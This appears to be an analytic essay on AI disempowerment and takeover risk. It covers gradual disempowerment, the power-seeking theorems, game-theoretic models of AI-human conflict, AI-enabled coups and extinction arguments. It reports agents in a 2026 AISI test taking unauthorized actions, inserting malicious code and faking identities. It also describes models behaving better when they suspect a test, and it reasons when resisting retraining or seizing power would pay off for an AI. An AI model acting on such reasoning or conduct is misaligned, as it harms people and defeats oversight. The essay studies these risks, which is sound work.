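"Disempowerment" needs to be defined as carefully as "control". In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2024) starts by distinguishing power over people, which is the ability to get them to do things they wouldn't otherwise do, from power to act, which is the capacity for a broad range of actions. Having power over people doesn't always disempower them. For example, a good basketball coach decides how his players train and where they play, but they have agreed to this and it helps them.

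Bales uses the two kinds of power to define three forms of disempowerment:

- domination, where AI systems have illegitimate power over people;
- incapacitation, where people lose the power to build good lives, for example because they can't get food or shelter;
- disenfranchisement, where humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilization.

Disenfranchisement is the form of disempowerment that most writers on AI takeover have in mind. It can occur without incapacitation, as when machines make every important decision but look after people well.

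The distinction also shows that AI can gain power without humans losing it. Humans would lose power if AI dominated them, but a scientist who discovers a cure for cancer gains the power to do many things, and so do her patients. AI is usually expected to seek power because money, computers and technology help with almost any goal, which is a reason to expect it to seek the power to do things. People would lose out only if it took resources they needed or used its new abilities against them.

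Bales thinks an AI's motive to disempower people depends heavily on the scope of its goals. A system that has to recommend a stock within the next minute needs very little, while one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, forever, might treat even minor human interference as a threat. He also suggests that AI would have a motive to control people only within a "Goldilocks zone", where it is strong enough to overpower them but still benefits from their labor or is threatened by their resistance. A much stronger system would have no use for human servants, though it might still take the land and energy that people depend on. Even within the zone, an AI might gain more from trade than from force, as countries often do. Bales thinks the case for expecting radical disempowerment is fairly strong if AI turns out to be vastly capable with unlimited ambitions, but he considers the arguments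 for expecting such AI speculative.

In one sense, though, the capacity to disempower people may be enough to disempower them. Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that a person who can interfere in your life at will dominates you even if he never does so, as a kind master dominates a slave. Bales accepts that AI systems with control of crucial military and economic systems would plausibly dominate people in this sense even if they never gave an order. On Pettit's view, then, a system that meets the capacity test could already have disempowered us without trying to take power, provided that nobody was able to stop it. This would not imply extinction, because a system can dominate people in this sense without killing anyone.

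Under Bales's categories, the ambiguous example in the September 3 summary, the overthrow of the US government, makes more sense as a step toward disempowering humanity than as a case of it. An AI that ruled in the government's place would dominate Americans, but humanity as a whole would keep its influence over civilization, as it did while the Allies occupied Germany and Japan after 1945. The AI might then go on to disempower everyone, since it would hold thousands of nuclear weapons and many of the world's largest data centers.

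Disempowerment doesn't have to be permanent. Bales allows that a system might disempower people while it was in the Goldilocks zone and leave them alone once it had outgrown them. Similarly, we say that an occupied country has lost its independence even if it regains it five years later. A law that required permanence would also be hard to apply, because no inspector could know in advance whether people would recover. But disempowerment must last for some minimum time. A system that locked every government out of its computers for an afternoon would cause chaos, but few people would say it had disempowered humanity.

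Rule by a few people using AI is harder to classify. Humanity is not disenfranchised in Bales's sense if a single human dictator makes the decisions, because a human is still shaping civilization. Yet Bales also says that a group that used AI to seize power would disempower all other humans. Both statements can be true because "humanity" can mean either the species or the people who belong to it. If a general used AI to seize the world, the species would still steer itself through him, but eight billion other people would have no say. The second meaning is better for a law, because few voters would be reassured that their dictator was human.

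### Losing power when nobody takes it

Humanity could also lose power without any person or machine seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do what those people do, companies and governments will need people less, and people will have less influence over them.

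Gradual disempowerment might begin when a company replaces most of its staff with AI because its competitors have. As this spreads, governments collect less tax from workers and more from the owners of AI, so they pay more attention to the owners. AI systems write most of the news and draft most of the laws. People can still vote, but they depend on AI to tell them what is going on, and officials depend on it to carry out any decision. The changes reinforce each other, since economic power influences politics and culture, which influence who gets economic power. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could become effectively irreversible.

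Political scientists have made a similar argument about countries that depend on oil revenue. A government that gets its money from oil has less need to bargain with its citizens over taxes, and so less reason to give them a say. Norway shows that this outcome isn't inevitable, but it was a rich democracy before it found oil.

A "plan and execute" test misses gradual disempowerment. One AI system might approve loans, another collect taxes, a third write the news and a fourth supply the army, each doing exactly what its owner wants. An inspector could correctly conclude that none of them can plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity. Testing them as a group wouldn't help, because the group has no plan either. The bill's performance test might catch some of these systems, since an AI that can replace most office workers probably exceeds people at most mental tasks. That test could therefore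 do more to prevent gradual disempowerment than the "plan and execute" test, even though it doesn't mention disempowerment. But companies could also replace people one profession at a time, with specialized systems that neither test would catch.

Experts disagree on whether gradual disempowerment counts as loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes cases where people passively cede control in its use of the term, while the international report discusses passive loss separately. Gruetzemacher classes gradual disempowerment as an accident from which people could recover, though with extreme losses.

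| Definition or scale | The July 2026 incident | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Loss of control, if read literally | Probably not, since each model still obeys |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Loss of control | Probably not, for the same reason |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Not a loss of control | Passive loss, which it treats separately |
| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | Not a loss of control, since there was a clear way to regain it | Loss of control |
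| Stix and colleagues | Deviation | Outside the scale |
| Gruetzemacher | Not a loss of control | Accidental loss of control |

Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidental losses of control. These are automatic cutoffs like the ones that halt trading when a stock market crashes. They could work well against AI systems that go out of control in minutes, but would work poorly against a change that takes thirty years, because there may never be a moment bad enough to trigger them.

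The main objection to gradual disempowerment is that people could stop it. If AI systems do what their owners and users want, people would still have their votes, their property, and excellent AI advisers to warn them of what was happening. It seems strange that they would all give up power they wanted to keep.

Companies and countries might have good reasons to automate even if they understand the risk. A company that refuses loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that refuses may fall behind its rivals. An AI adviser that is loyal to a company will help it compete, which speeds up automation. Similarly, people have understood for decades that carbon emissions warm the planet, and emissions have mostly kept rising.

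Governments do sometimes stop a profitable activity that harms everyone, as when they agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But those governments depended on their citizens, and that dependence would be disappearing. The objection is therefore a good reason to think that people could change course early on, but a much weaker reason to think that they could do so after governments had stopped needing them.

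### Whether disempowerment is as bad as extinction

Some writers on AI risk treat permanent disempowerment as about as bad as extinction, mainly because of how they value the future. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he believed most people would say the opposite. His reason was that only the second war would end a human history that might otherwise last another billion years.

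Bostrom put a number on this in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). If Earth can support a billion people at a time for a billion years, and each lives for about a century, the future could contain

10⁹ people × 10⁹ years / 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives.

That is more than a million times the number of people alive today. If disempowerment destroyed nearly all the value of that future, the survival of today's eight billion people would make little difference to the total. Bostrom and Ord can therefore class such disempowerment, like extinction, as an existential catastrophe.

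But disempowerment might not destroy that value. If machines let a billion contented people live on Earth for a billion years, all 10¹⁶ lives would still be lived. Humanity would lose self-government and whatever it might have done beyond Earth.

Bales describes an even milder case, in which people keep most of Earth and run it themselves while AI systems take the rest of the galaxy. Someone who thinks most of the future's value lies in settling the galaxy could see this as an almost total loss, unless the machines' civilization was itself valuable, but people who care mainly about life on Earth would see hardly any loss. Bales leaves open whether this counts as disempowerment.

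People who care most about those already alive have a simpler reason to think extinction is worse. It would kill everyone they love, whereas disempowerment might leave those people alive and fairly happy. Survivors could also win their freedom back someday. Survival isn't all that matters, since many people have risked death rather than live under foreign rule. But most of them hoped that others would live to be free, and extinction would make that impossible.

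Disempowerment could also be worse than extinction, if whoever held power kept people alive in misery. But Bales notes that some forms of disempowerment might be desirable, and he contrasts the loss of democratic control with a cruel dictator losing control of society.

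## Whether a system able to disempower humanity would try

Karnofsky assumed for the sake of argument that AI systems would want to defeat humanity. A system can meet the definition without wanting to disempower humanity, so anyone who argues from the definition to extinction by takeover needs some reason to expect the system to attempt one.

A system might try to take power to serve goals of its own, or because somebody ordered it to. Most writers on AI risk concentrate on the system's own goals, and their argument usually goes like this:

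1. Capable AI systems will pursue goals.
2. Training doesn't reliably give a system the goals its developers intended.
3. Power helps with nearly any goal, and so does staying switched on.
4. A system that could take power from humanity would therefore have a reason to do it.

### From goals to power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, expects developers to keep building AI agents on purpose, because agents that can do people's jobs could be worth a lot of money. But an agent can pursue a goal for an hour without having one that lasts for years. An agent that books flights, for example, needs no goal beyond booking the ticket.

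Training can produce the wrong goal even when developers are careful. They may reward a system for something that is easy to measure but isn't quite what they want. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, mentions a simulated gardener that was rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and learned to put a bucket over its head. In other cases the reward is fine, but the system learns a different goal that coincided with it during training. An agent trained to open chests with keys came to value the keys as well, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. A system can therefore behave well throughout training and still cause trouble when its circumstances change, as they would greatly if it had the chance to overpower every government.

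Philosophers call the claim about power "instrumental convergence", because agents with different final goals converge on the same means. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008). He argued that unless its builders took special care, a robot whose only goal was to win at chess would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. In "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), Bostrom listed staying in existence, keeping the same goals, becoming more intelligent and acquiring resources among the means that would help with a wide range of final goals.

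The chess robot would take power from people because they own the computers it could use and might switch it off, even though it has no hostility toward them. Carlsmith's argument and a similar one by the philosopher Leonard Dung rely on this idea.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, formalized part of this reasoning mathematically. Its model has an agent that chooses actions to move between a finite number of states, each with a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time.

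They defined the power of a state as, roughly, how well an agent starting there could do on average across the goals it might have:

power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)].

V(s) is the most reward the agent could collect starting from state s. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the formula subtracts because power concerns the future. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and a reward one step later counts for γ times as much. The average is over all the reward functions the agent might have. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

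A small example shows why such an agent tends to avoid shutdown. Suppose it can either switch off forever or stay on and settle in one of three other states. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four final states. Switching off earns the highest reward in six of them, and a patient agent does better by staying on in the other 18.

Turner and colleagues proved this in general. Suppose one action leads to a region of the world that contains a copy of everything a second action leads to, apart from the labels on the states, and the agent can't reach either region any other way. Then at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favor the first action, which offers more options, as favor the second. Shutdown offers only one option, so the rewards usually favor another action.

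The theorem assumes an agent that acts perfectly and cares only about which states it visits. Real systems make mistakes, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, found the same tendency in many imperfect ways of making decisions, provided that changing some setting can redirect them toward different outcomes. More power doesn't always make a state more likely to be the best choice, though. In an example in the appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, a state with a power of 3/4 is less likely to be best than one with a power of 2/3, because going to the first state can be a detour.

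The theorem also doesn't model people. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but didn't prove, that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Counting possible rewards shows what most conceivable agents would do, but the agents that companies train may behave differently.

### Wanting some power and wanting all of it

Thorstad thinks that writers on AI risk don't clearly separate three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue power, and that they will pursue so much of it that success would permanently disempower humanity. The first is fairly easy to show, the second is harder, and the third is much harder. More money would help most people with their plans, but few of them rob banks, and fewer still try to rule the world. Fear of failure is only part of the reason, since most people also care about others and would find ruling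 the world unappealing.

Thorstad attacks the theorem with a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the off state with a closed region of many connected states where the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep. If the region is large enough, the theorem implies that most rearrangements of the rewards favor going there. The same problem arises in the example with four final states. If we split "off" into nine slightly different versions, there are 12 final states, and switching off is best in three quarters of the orders, although nothing important has changed. Either developers could make AI safe by offering it Dreamland, or a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same. Thorstad finds the second answer more plausible, but if it is right, we can also learn little about whether an agent would avoid shutdown by counting states.

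He adds that rearranged goals may not be goals the agent could easily have had. A decent person is unlikely to harm an old woman at a crossing, even though there are many more ways to harm her than to help her. That person's conduct depends on how they developed, and an AI's conduct similarly depends on how its developers trained it.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow supposed that an agent's desires were random and asked which choices rationality alone would favor. He found biases toward leaving less to chance, keeping one's present desires, and having more choices later, but none toward the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. He concluded that the biases he found give at best weak support to the idea that catastrophe is the default. According to Thorstad, Gallow also says that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, because the agent would have fewer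 others to deal with.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require a bias toward keeping one's goals either. An agent that gives up chess isn't failing to pursue any goal it still has. This seems right as a point about rationality, but it offers little reassurance in practice. A system that wants as many chess victories as possible over the next century can predict that giving up chess would mean fewer of them, so it has a reason to resist the change for as long as it still wants the victories.

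These criticisms seriously weaken the case that nearly any capable system would attempt a takeover, however it was trained. But, as Tarsney notes of Gallow and Thorstad, they mostly show that the claim lacks support and don't try to prove it false.

### When absolute power is within reach

Tarsney rebuilt the argument with weaker assumptions. In his version, an agent has more power in one situation than in another if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities over outcomes. An agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose situation A over situation B if A lets it bring about everything that B does and more. Survival usually fits this pattern because a living agent can choose not to act, which has roughly the same result as being dead, and can also bring about other outcomes.

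Most actions close off some possibilities while opening others. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One kind of power lets an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving the other nine at 1/12 each. An agent that would be happy with anything except one disaster prefers the first kind, because ruling out the disaster guarantees it a good outcome, while the second kind gives it only an 11/12 chance. An agent that wants only one of the ten outcomes prefers the second kind, which gives it a 1/4 chance instead of 1/9. Which kind of power is greater therefore depends on what the agent wants. Tarsney proved that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown.

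The difficulty largely disappears if an agent can get absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever the agent wants, no position is better than absolute power, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence predicts more about systems with a good chance of near-absolute power than about systems in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't hope for it.

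The capacity test doesn't mention motives, but it picks out systems that could take control from everyone else, which are close to the systems for which Tarsney thinks the argument works best. The match isn't exact, because a system might disempower humanity and still face rival AI systems, or need years to build anything without human workers. Tarsney also makes exceptions for agents whose prospects are already very good without more power, and for agents that would have to give up too much to get it.

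Gaining power also doesn't always mean taking it from others. In one of Tarsney's examples, some friends order a pizza together, and each is so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings, so they all have absolute power over the pizza. People and AI systems could share power like this only if they wanted similar things or were willing to give way to each other, so the systems' actual goals matter a lot. Tarsney takes no position on how hard it is to give them good goals.

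### Reasons to hold back

Suppose a failed takeover would get a system nothing. If it cares only about results, an attempt is worthwhile when

p × W > S,

where p is its chance of success, W is how good the world would be after a successful takeover, judged by the system's own goals, and S is how good the world would be if it carried on as before. If W is 100 and S is 90, the system should attack only if its chance of success is above 90%.

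An aligned system would care about people governing themselves and would consider a world in which it had taken that away a bad one, so it wouldn't try to disempower humanity even if it were certain to succeed. Its values needn't be perfect. Thorstad's example of harmless misalignment is a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. To be a threat, a system must care far too little about whether it disempowers people, or care so much about something else that it outweighs everything.

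Limited goals raise S. A system that only has to recommend a stock in the next minute, as in Bales's example, can get nearly all it wants without taking over anyone's army. Limited goals offer less protection if the system also wants certainty, because a robot that has fetched the coffee might still see some value in guarding the cup to raise the chance of success from 99% to 99.9%. Developers also have commercial reasons to build agents with much broader goals, since a customer may want one that can run a business for years.

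The risk of failure lowers p, and it probably explains a lot of good behavior among people. But it offers the least protection against systems able to disempower humanity, because on a strict reading of "sufficient capabilities", such a system would succeed if it tried, so p is close to 1. A system may also have little chance of keeping what it has. If its developer is about to retrain it to have different goals, S may be only 5, and even a 10% chance of success would justify an attempt.

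### Payoffs from war and trade

Systems with the wrong goals might still leave us alone if peace served those goals better than conflict. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to examine when that would be the case. Their model treats "humans" and "AIs" as two players, each of which can either attack the other or ignore it and pursue its own goals. Attacking means trying to disempower or destroy the other player permanently, and shutting an AI down or retraining it counts as a human attack. This table shows their invented payoffs, with the AIs' payoff first.

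| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000; 1,000 | 5,000; 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | 0; 5,000 | 3,000; 3,000 |

Salib and Goldstein model the conflict between humans and AIs as a prisoner's dilemma. If humans attack, the AIs get a payoff of 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. If humans leave them alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. Attacking is better for the AIs either way, and the same reasoning applies to humans, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although both could have had 3,000. Salib and Goldstein think current law creates this dilemma, because AI systems are property and their owners have every incentive to replace one whose goals are even partly wrong.

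Giving AIs a right not to be deleted secures peace in the model only under some payoffs. In one version, the right raises the AIs' payoff for obeying humans who exploit them to 1,500 and leaves those humans with 3,500. The AIs then do better by obeying than by attacking, and humans do better by exploiting them than by leaving them alone. But if a one-sided attack gains 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile. That leaves them with less than the 3,000 they would get by ignoring the AIs, so the arrangement fails. The AIs might also expect humans to withdraw the right later.

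Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue. An AI could then earn computing time by developing a vaccine, and a court could enforce the deal. Each trade is worth only 3 to each side, but the two sides can keep trading unless they go to war. After 1,667 trades each side has 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking. Both sides might still attack, because neither wants to be caught trading when the other strikes. But each side now does better by keeping the peace as long as it expects the other to do so.

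The model ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just mean more trades were needed, but this is true only if the players are very patient. If each trade counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 / 0.001, or 3,000, which is less than 5,000. For the series to be worth more than 5,000, the discount has to be below 0.06% per trade. The numbers are arbitrary, but the problem is real for an AI that expects its developer to replace it within months, or for a government that expects the AI to become much stronger.

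The model is also mainly about systems of moderate power, for which a war would be risky. Salib and Goldstein say that if a system could reliably overpower humanity, giving it rights would make no difference, because "We are dead either way." Elsewhere they argue, less pessimistically, that even an AI that would win a war has reason to attack only if attacking is worth more to it than continued cooperation. War might destroy the factories it wanted, and it could gain from trade even if it were better than people at everything. If an hour of its computing time is worth $1,000 in research and $50 in bookkeeping, it gains by paying a person $40 an hour to do the books. It would lose all interest in peace only if it could win with almost no losses or had nothing to gain from human work. Some systems able to disempower humanity would meet neither condition.

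But the terms of peace get worse for people as the AI gets stronger. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can therefore expect 40% from war, and both would prefer a peaceful split that gives them more. Suppose instead that the AI has a 95% chance of winning and a war would destroy only 5%. The AI can then expect about 90% from war, so it would accept peace only if people kept less than a tenth, which might itself amount to disempowerment.

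The payoffs are also the same whether the AI disempowers people or destroys them. But a conqueror who kills everybody loses their labor, while one who rules them can keep it, perhaps on better terms than before. The prospect of trade is therefore a better reason for an AI not to exterminate us than not to take power.

### When people give the order

Some people want power over others, so a system with no ambitions of its own could attempt a takeover because its owner told it to. Alignment doesn't prevent this if it only means doing what the owner wants, and a perfectly obedient system may be the most useful kind for a would-be dictator.

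Until now, people who wanted to seize a country needed many others to help them. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed. In March 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's own factories and bridges, and his armaments minister, Albert Speer, worked to obstruct the order. AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove this check if it obeyed every command. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes this argument at length. Its main concerns are AI workforces loyal to a single leader, loyalties secretly built into AI systems, and one small group having the strongest systems to itself.

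How likely such an order is depends partly on how many people could give it. If only a few executives and officials control a system, the risk comes from their ambitions and their fear of each other. Two governments with such systems could face payoffs like those in Salib and Goldstein's table, and each might strike because it expected the other to. If anyone can download the system, the most dangerous person in the world can use it. In 1995 Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that had recruited trained scientists and expected an apocalyptic war, killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, and a group like that would probably be willing to give the order.

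Developers can train a system to refuse illegitimate orders, and a government can require several people to approve dangerous ones. But the system then has to judge which orders are legitimate. If it judges badly, it might refuse to shut down when it should, or help a usurper who has a convincing story. Armies may also insist on weapons that don't refuse orders. Making a system more obedient can therefore reduce the danger from its own goals but increase the danger from its owner's.

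### How AI systems behave in tests

Testing what a system will do is harder than testing what it can do. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, calls it "a significantly harder scientific problem", because testers have to find out whether a model would misbehave if it had the opportunity.

AISI accidentally gathered evidence on this question from July 25 to 28, 2026, while testing how well AI agents could solve two cybersecurity challenges. The agents had open internet access, and some safety filters were switched off. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports that agents took 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source software project. An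 agent also created fake online identities to deceive people. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no real-world harm.

Nobody had told the models to stay off the internet, and AISI wasn't sure at first how much the models had believed they were in a fictional scenario, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). That uncertainty matters because attacking a character in an exercise shows much less about a system's goals than attacking a person does.

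In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), AISI replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person. The attack rate did not fall, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Its conduct is therefore hard to explain as a simple misunderstanding about who would get hurt.

The gap between what the model said and what it did also weakens one of Thorstad's arguments. He asked an older model, GPT-4o, to imagine that it was superintelligent and had the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad took this as a sign that language models understand human values too well to pursue an instruction at any cost. But Mythos 5 attacked even though it apparently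 understood the harm too.

In its own assessment of the AISI incident in October, Anthropic called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". That criticism doesn't show that Mythos 5 wanted power. Like OpenAI's agents in the same month, it was apparently trying to complete a test. This is instrumental reasoning on a small scale, where a system treats a stranger's project as a means to its task. A takeover would require a much larger goal and a willingness to do far more harm.

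Such conduct also seems to be rare. Anthropic searched its records after four other incidents, in which evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access but had mistakenly connected it to the internet. As part of the search, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier tests of whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. The tests found no confirmed cases, though developers have since released much stronger models.

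Newer Claude models attacked less often when AISI replayed the July scenario, but they also said more often that they were in a test. The replays alone don't show whether Anthropic improved the models' values or the models behaved better because they suspected a test.

Passing a safety test becomes weaker evidence that a system is harmless as systems get better at recognizing tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new system has a 10% chance of being dangerous, meaning that it would take power if it could, and that harmless systems always pass. If a dangerous system fails 90% of the time, a pass reduces the chance that the new system is dangerous to about 1%. If a dangerous system recognizes the tests and fails only 5% of the time, a pass reduces that chance only to about 9.5%. Failed tests are still informative because they show that training can leave a model willing to harm strangers,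 but they don't show how often a stronger model would do so or whether it would aim for power.

On October 20, METR published its review of the misalignment part of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe because of misaligned goals. METR's best guess was that this was right, but more because of the models' limited capabilities than because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic had withheld some evidence from the public version, and that evidence led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

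METR's reassurance depends on a system's limited capabilities, so it can't apply to one that meets the capacity test. To be reassured about such a system, we would need evidence that its goals were safe and that the people in charge of it wouldn't order a takeover.

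## Whether a takeover would kill everyone

Human conquerors have usually left most of the conquered alive, because they wanted taxes, workers and soldiers. An AI system that had disempowered humanity might not need any of these. It would have seized power either for its own goals or on somebody's orders, but knowing which would not be enough to predict what would happen to people afterward.

The last factor in the three-step formula is the chance that everyone dies, given that a takeover succeeds. It depends on whether the AI would have reason to kill people or let them die, and on whether it could reach all of them. A system that could easily kill everyone might have no reason to, and one that wanted everyone dead might still fail to reach people on remote islands.

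### The case for death

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, made the best-known case for extinction in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think a superintelligence with almost any goal could achieve more by using the matter and energy we depend on, so people would die mainly as a side effect, not because the AI hated them. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said superhuman AI would kill us all if anybody built it soon with anything like modern methods.

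Staff at the institute reached the same conclusion. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) calls human extinction the "expected outcome" of building superintelligence with today's understanding. It uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity, including economic, scientific and military ones. Such an AI would be much stronger than one that could only just overpower the world's governments, and the difference affects whether people survive.

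In *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, Soares (2023) considered why an AI completely indifferent to people would kill them. One reason is that living things contain energy it could use. Soares recalled, without checking, that burning all the living things on a square meter of land gives about ten times the energy that sunlight delivers there in a day. The sun holds vastly more, but an AI could use both. If it surrounded the sun with collectors, the Earth would freeze and everyone would die, even if the AI did nothing to them directly.

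Soares's second reason is that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might rival the first. The first could prevent this by watching everybody forever, but he thinks killing them would be easier.

Ordinary industry could make the Earth uninhabitable long before anyone enclosed the sun. People use about 20 trillion watts of power, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight. Nearly all the energy machines use ends up as heat. If an AI economy ran on fusion and doubled its energy use every year from today's level, its waste heat would match the absorbed sunlight in about 13 years, and most of the surface would be far too hot for people. An AI could avoid this by moving its factories into space or growing more slowly, but it would need a reason to do so.

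### What it would cost to spare us

Paul Christiano replied beneath Soares's post that a takeover was reasonably likely to kill billions of people, but he put the chance closer to 50% than 99%. He agreed that rapid industrialization could wreck the climate, and thought this a more plausible cause of death than solar collectors. He objected that Soares had not asked how much an AI would gain by letting us die, which Christiano guessed was between a billionth and a trillionth of its total resources.

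A simple calculation shows how the figure can be so small. The universe is expanding, so some galaxies pass permanently out of reach every year. Suppose an AI that wants to use as much of the universe as possible loses one five-billionth of it for each year of delay, and that keeping the Earth livable delays it by a month. It then loses

1/12 × 1/5,000,000,000 = 1/60,000,000,000.

The same share of the world's annual output, about $120 trillion, is $2,000. Humanity spends far more than that on protecting frogs. Christiano pointed out that people also give up more than a trillionth of their resources to respect gods they don't believe in and to avoid killing strangers they hardly care about. An AI with similarly faint concern for us might therefore accept the delay.

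In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research also expected a delay of probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. He noted that keeping people alive would be easier for an AI than preserving the Earth, because it could move them into shelters and let its industry ruin everything outside.

But a small share of the universe is still an enormous amount, and the argument works only if the AI measures its losses as shares of the total. A commenter on the notes imagined an AI that counts each human death as a loss of 1, each star it uses for its own purposes as a gain of 1,000, and each star it gives to people as a gain of 10. This AI would never give us a star, but it would sacrifice up to 8 million stars to avoid killing 8 billion people. The commenter concluded that it would spare us, but that depends on how many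 stars it would lose by doing so. If the reachable universe has 20 billion galaxies of 100 billion stars each, one part in 60 billion is about 33 billion stars, and this AI would let everyone die.

Christiano's argument still holds if the AI cares less about each additional galaxy as it gets more of them, much as a billionaire hardly notices another $2,000, or if it sets aside a tiny fraction of its resources for minor aims. People often behave in one of these ways, but nobody knows whether an AI would.

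Greenblatt gives three more reasons why slight concern might fail to protect us:

- The AI might be impatient. If it cared half as much about anything that came a month later, a month's delay would cost it half of what it wanted. But an AI like that would also have less reason to attempt a slow takeover and more reason to accept a deal.
- Several AIs might be in a race. A month makes almost no difference to what they can all get together, but whichever one pauses could lose its share to the others.
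- The AI might never get around to it. People and organizations are bad at acting on tiny preferences that have nothing to do with their main work.

Christiano considered war between powerful AIs the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Soares expects such wars to be short, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. Rival AIs might instead agree to divide everything between them and leave us out, as European powers left out Africans when they drew colonial borders across the continent. Our survival would then depend on whether any of the AIs cared enough to ask for it as part of the deal.

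### Concern for people as they are

Soares accepted that an AI might well care slightly about "something kinda like humans", but he doubted that this would save us. An AI that valued some feature of people could get more of it by building an improved version, much as people who liked wolves bred them into pugs. If it valued human gratitude, for example, it could run simple simulated people who thanked it all day. Soares counted replacing humanity with an optimized imitation as killing us, and it would also be extinction in the ordinary sense.

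Another commenter on his post explained why this problem might get worse as systems become more capable. For a modestly capable system, the easiest way to get something human-like may be to look after actual humans. A superintelligence would have many more options, and it would be surprising if real people were the best of them by its standards.

This is a strong argument against relying on an AI's taste for human qualities, but a much weaker one against relying on its respect for beings who already exist. A decent landlord doesn't replace her tenants with more cheerful ones, because she cares what her current tenants want. A third commenter suggested that AI might learn this kind of respect from human culture, which has many rules about leaving others alone. Such an AI would avoid harming the people it found, though it wouldn't create people if there were none.

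An AI that cared a lot about people probably wouldn't have taken over, so a takeover makes it less likely that the AI cares about people at all. The commenter who imagined trading lives for stars put the chance of even slight concern, from any source, at no more than 10–15%. On this view, developers who had managed to make an AI care about people for their own sake would probably have prevented the takeover too.

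Christiano would answer that leaving us alive is far easier for an AI than leaving us in charge, because it may only have to give up a sixty-billionth of its resources rather than absolute power. He thought preferences form in messy ways, and that there are many ways an AI could care a little about the civilization that created it. Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly, and keep caring as it becomes far more capable, is almost as hard as solving alignment entirely.

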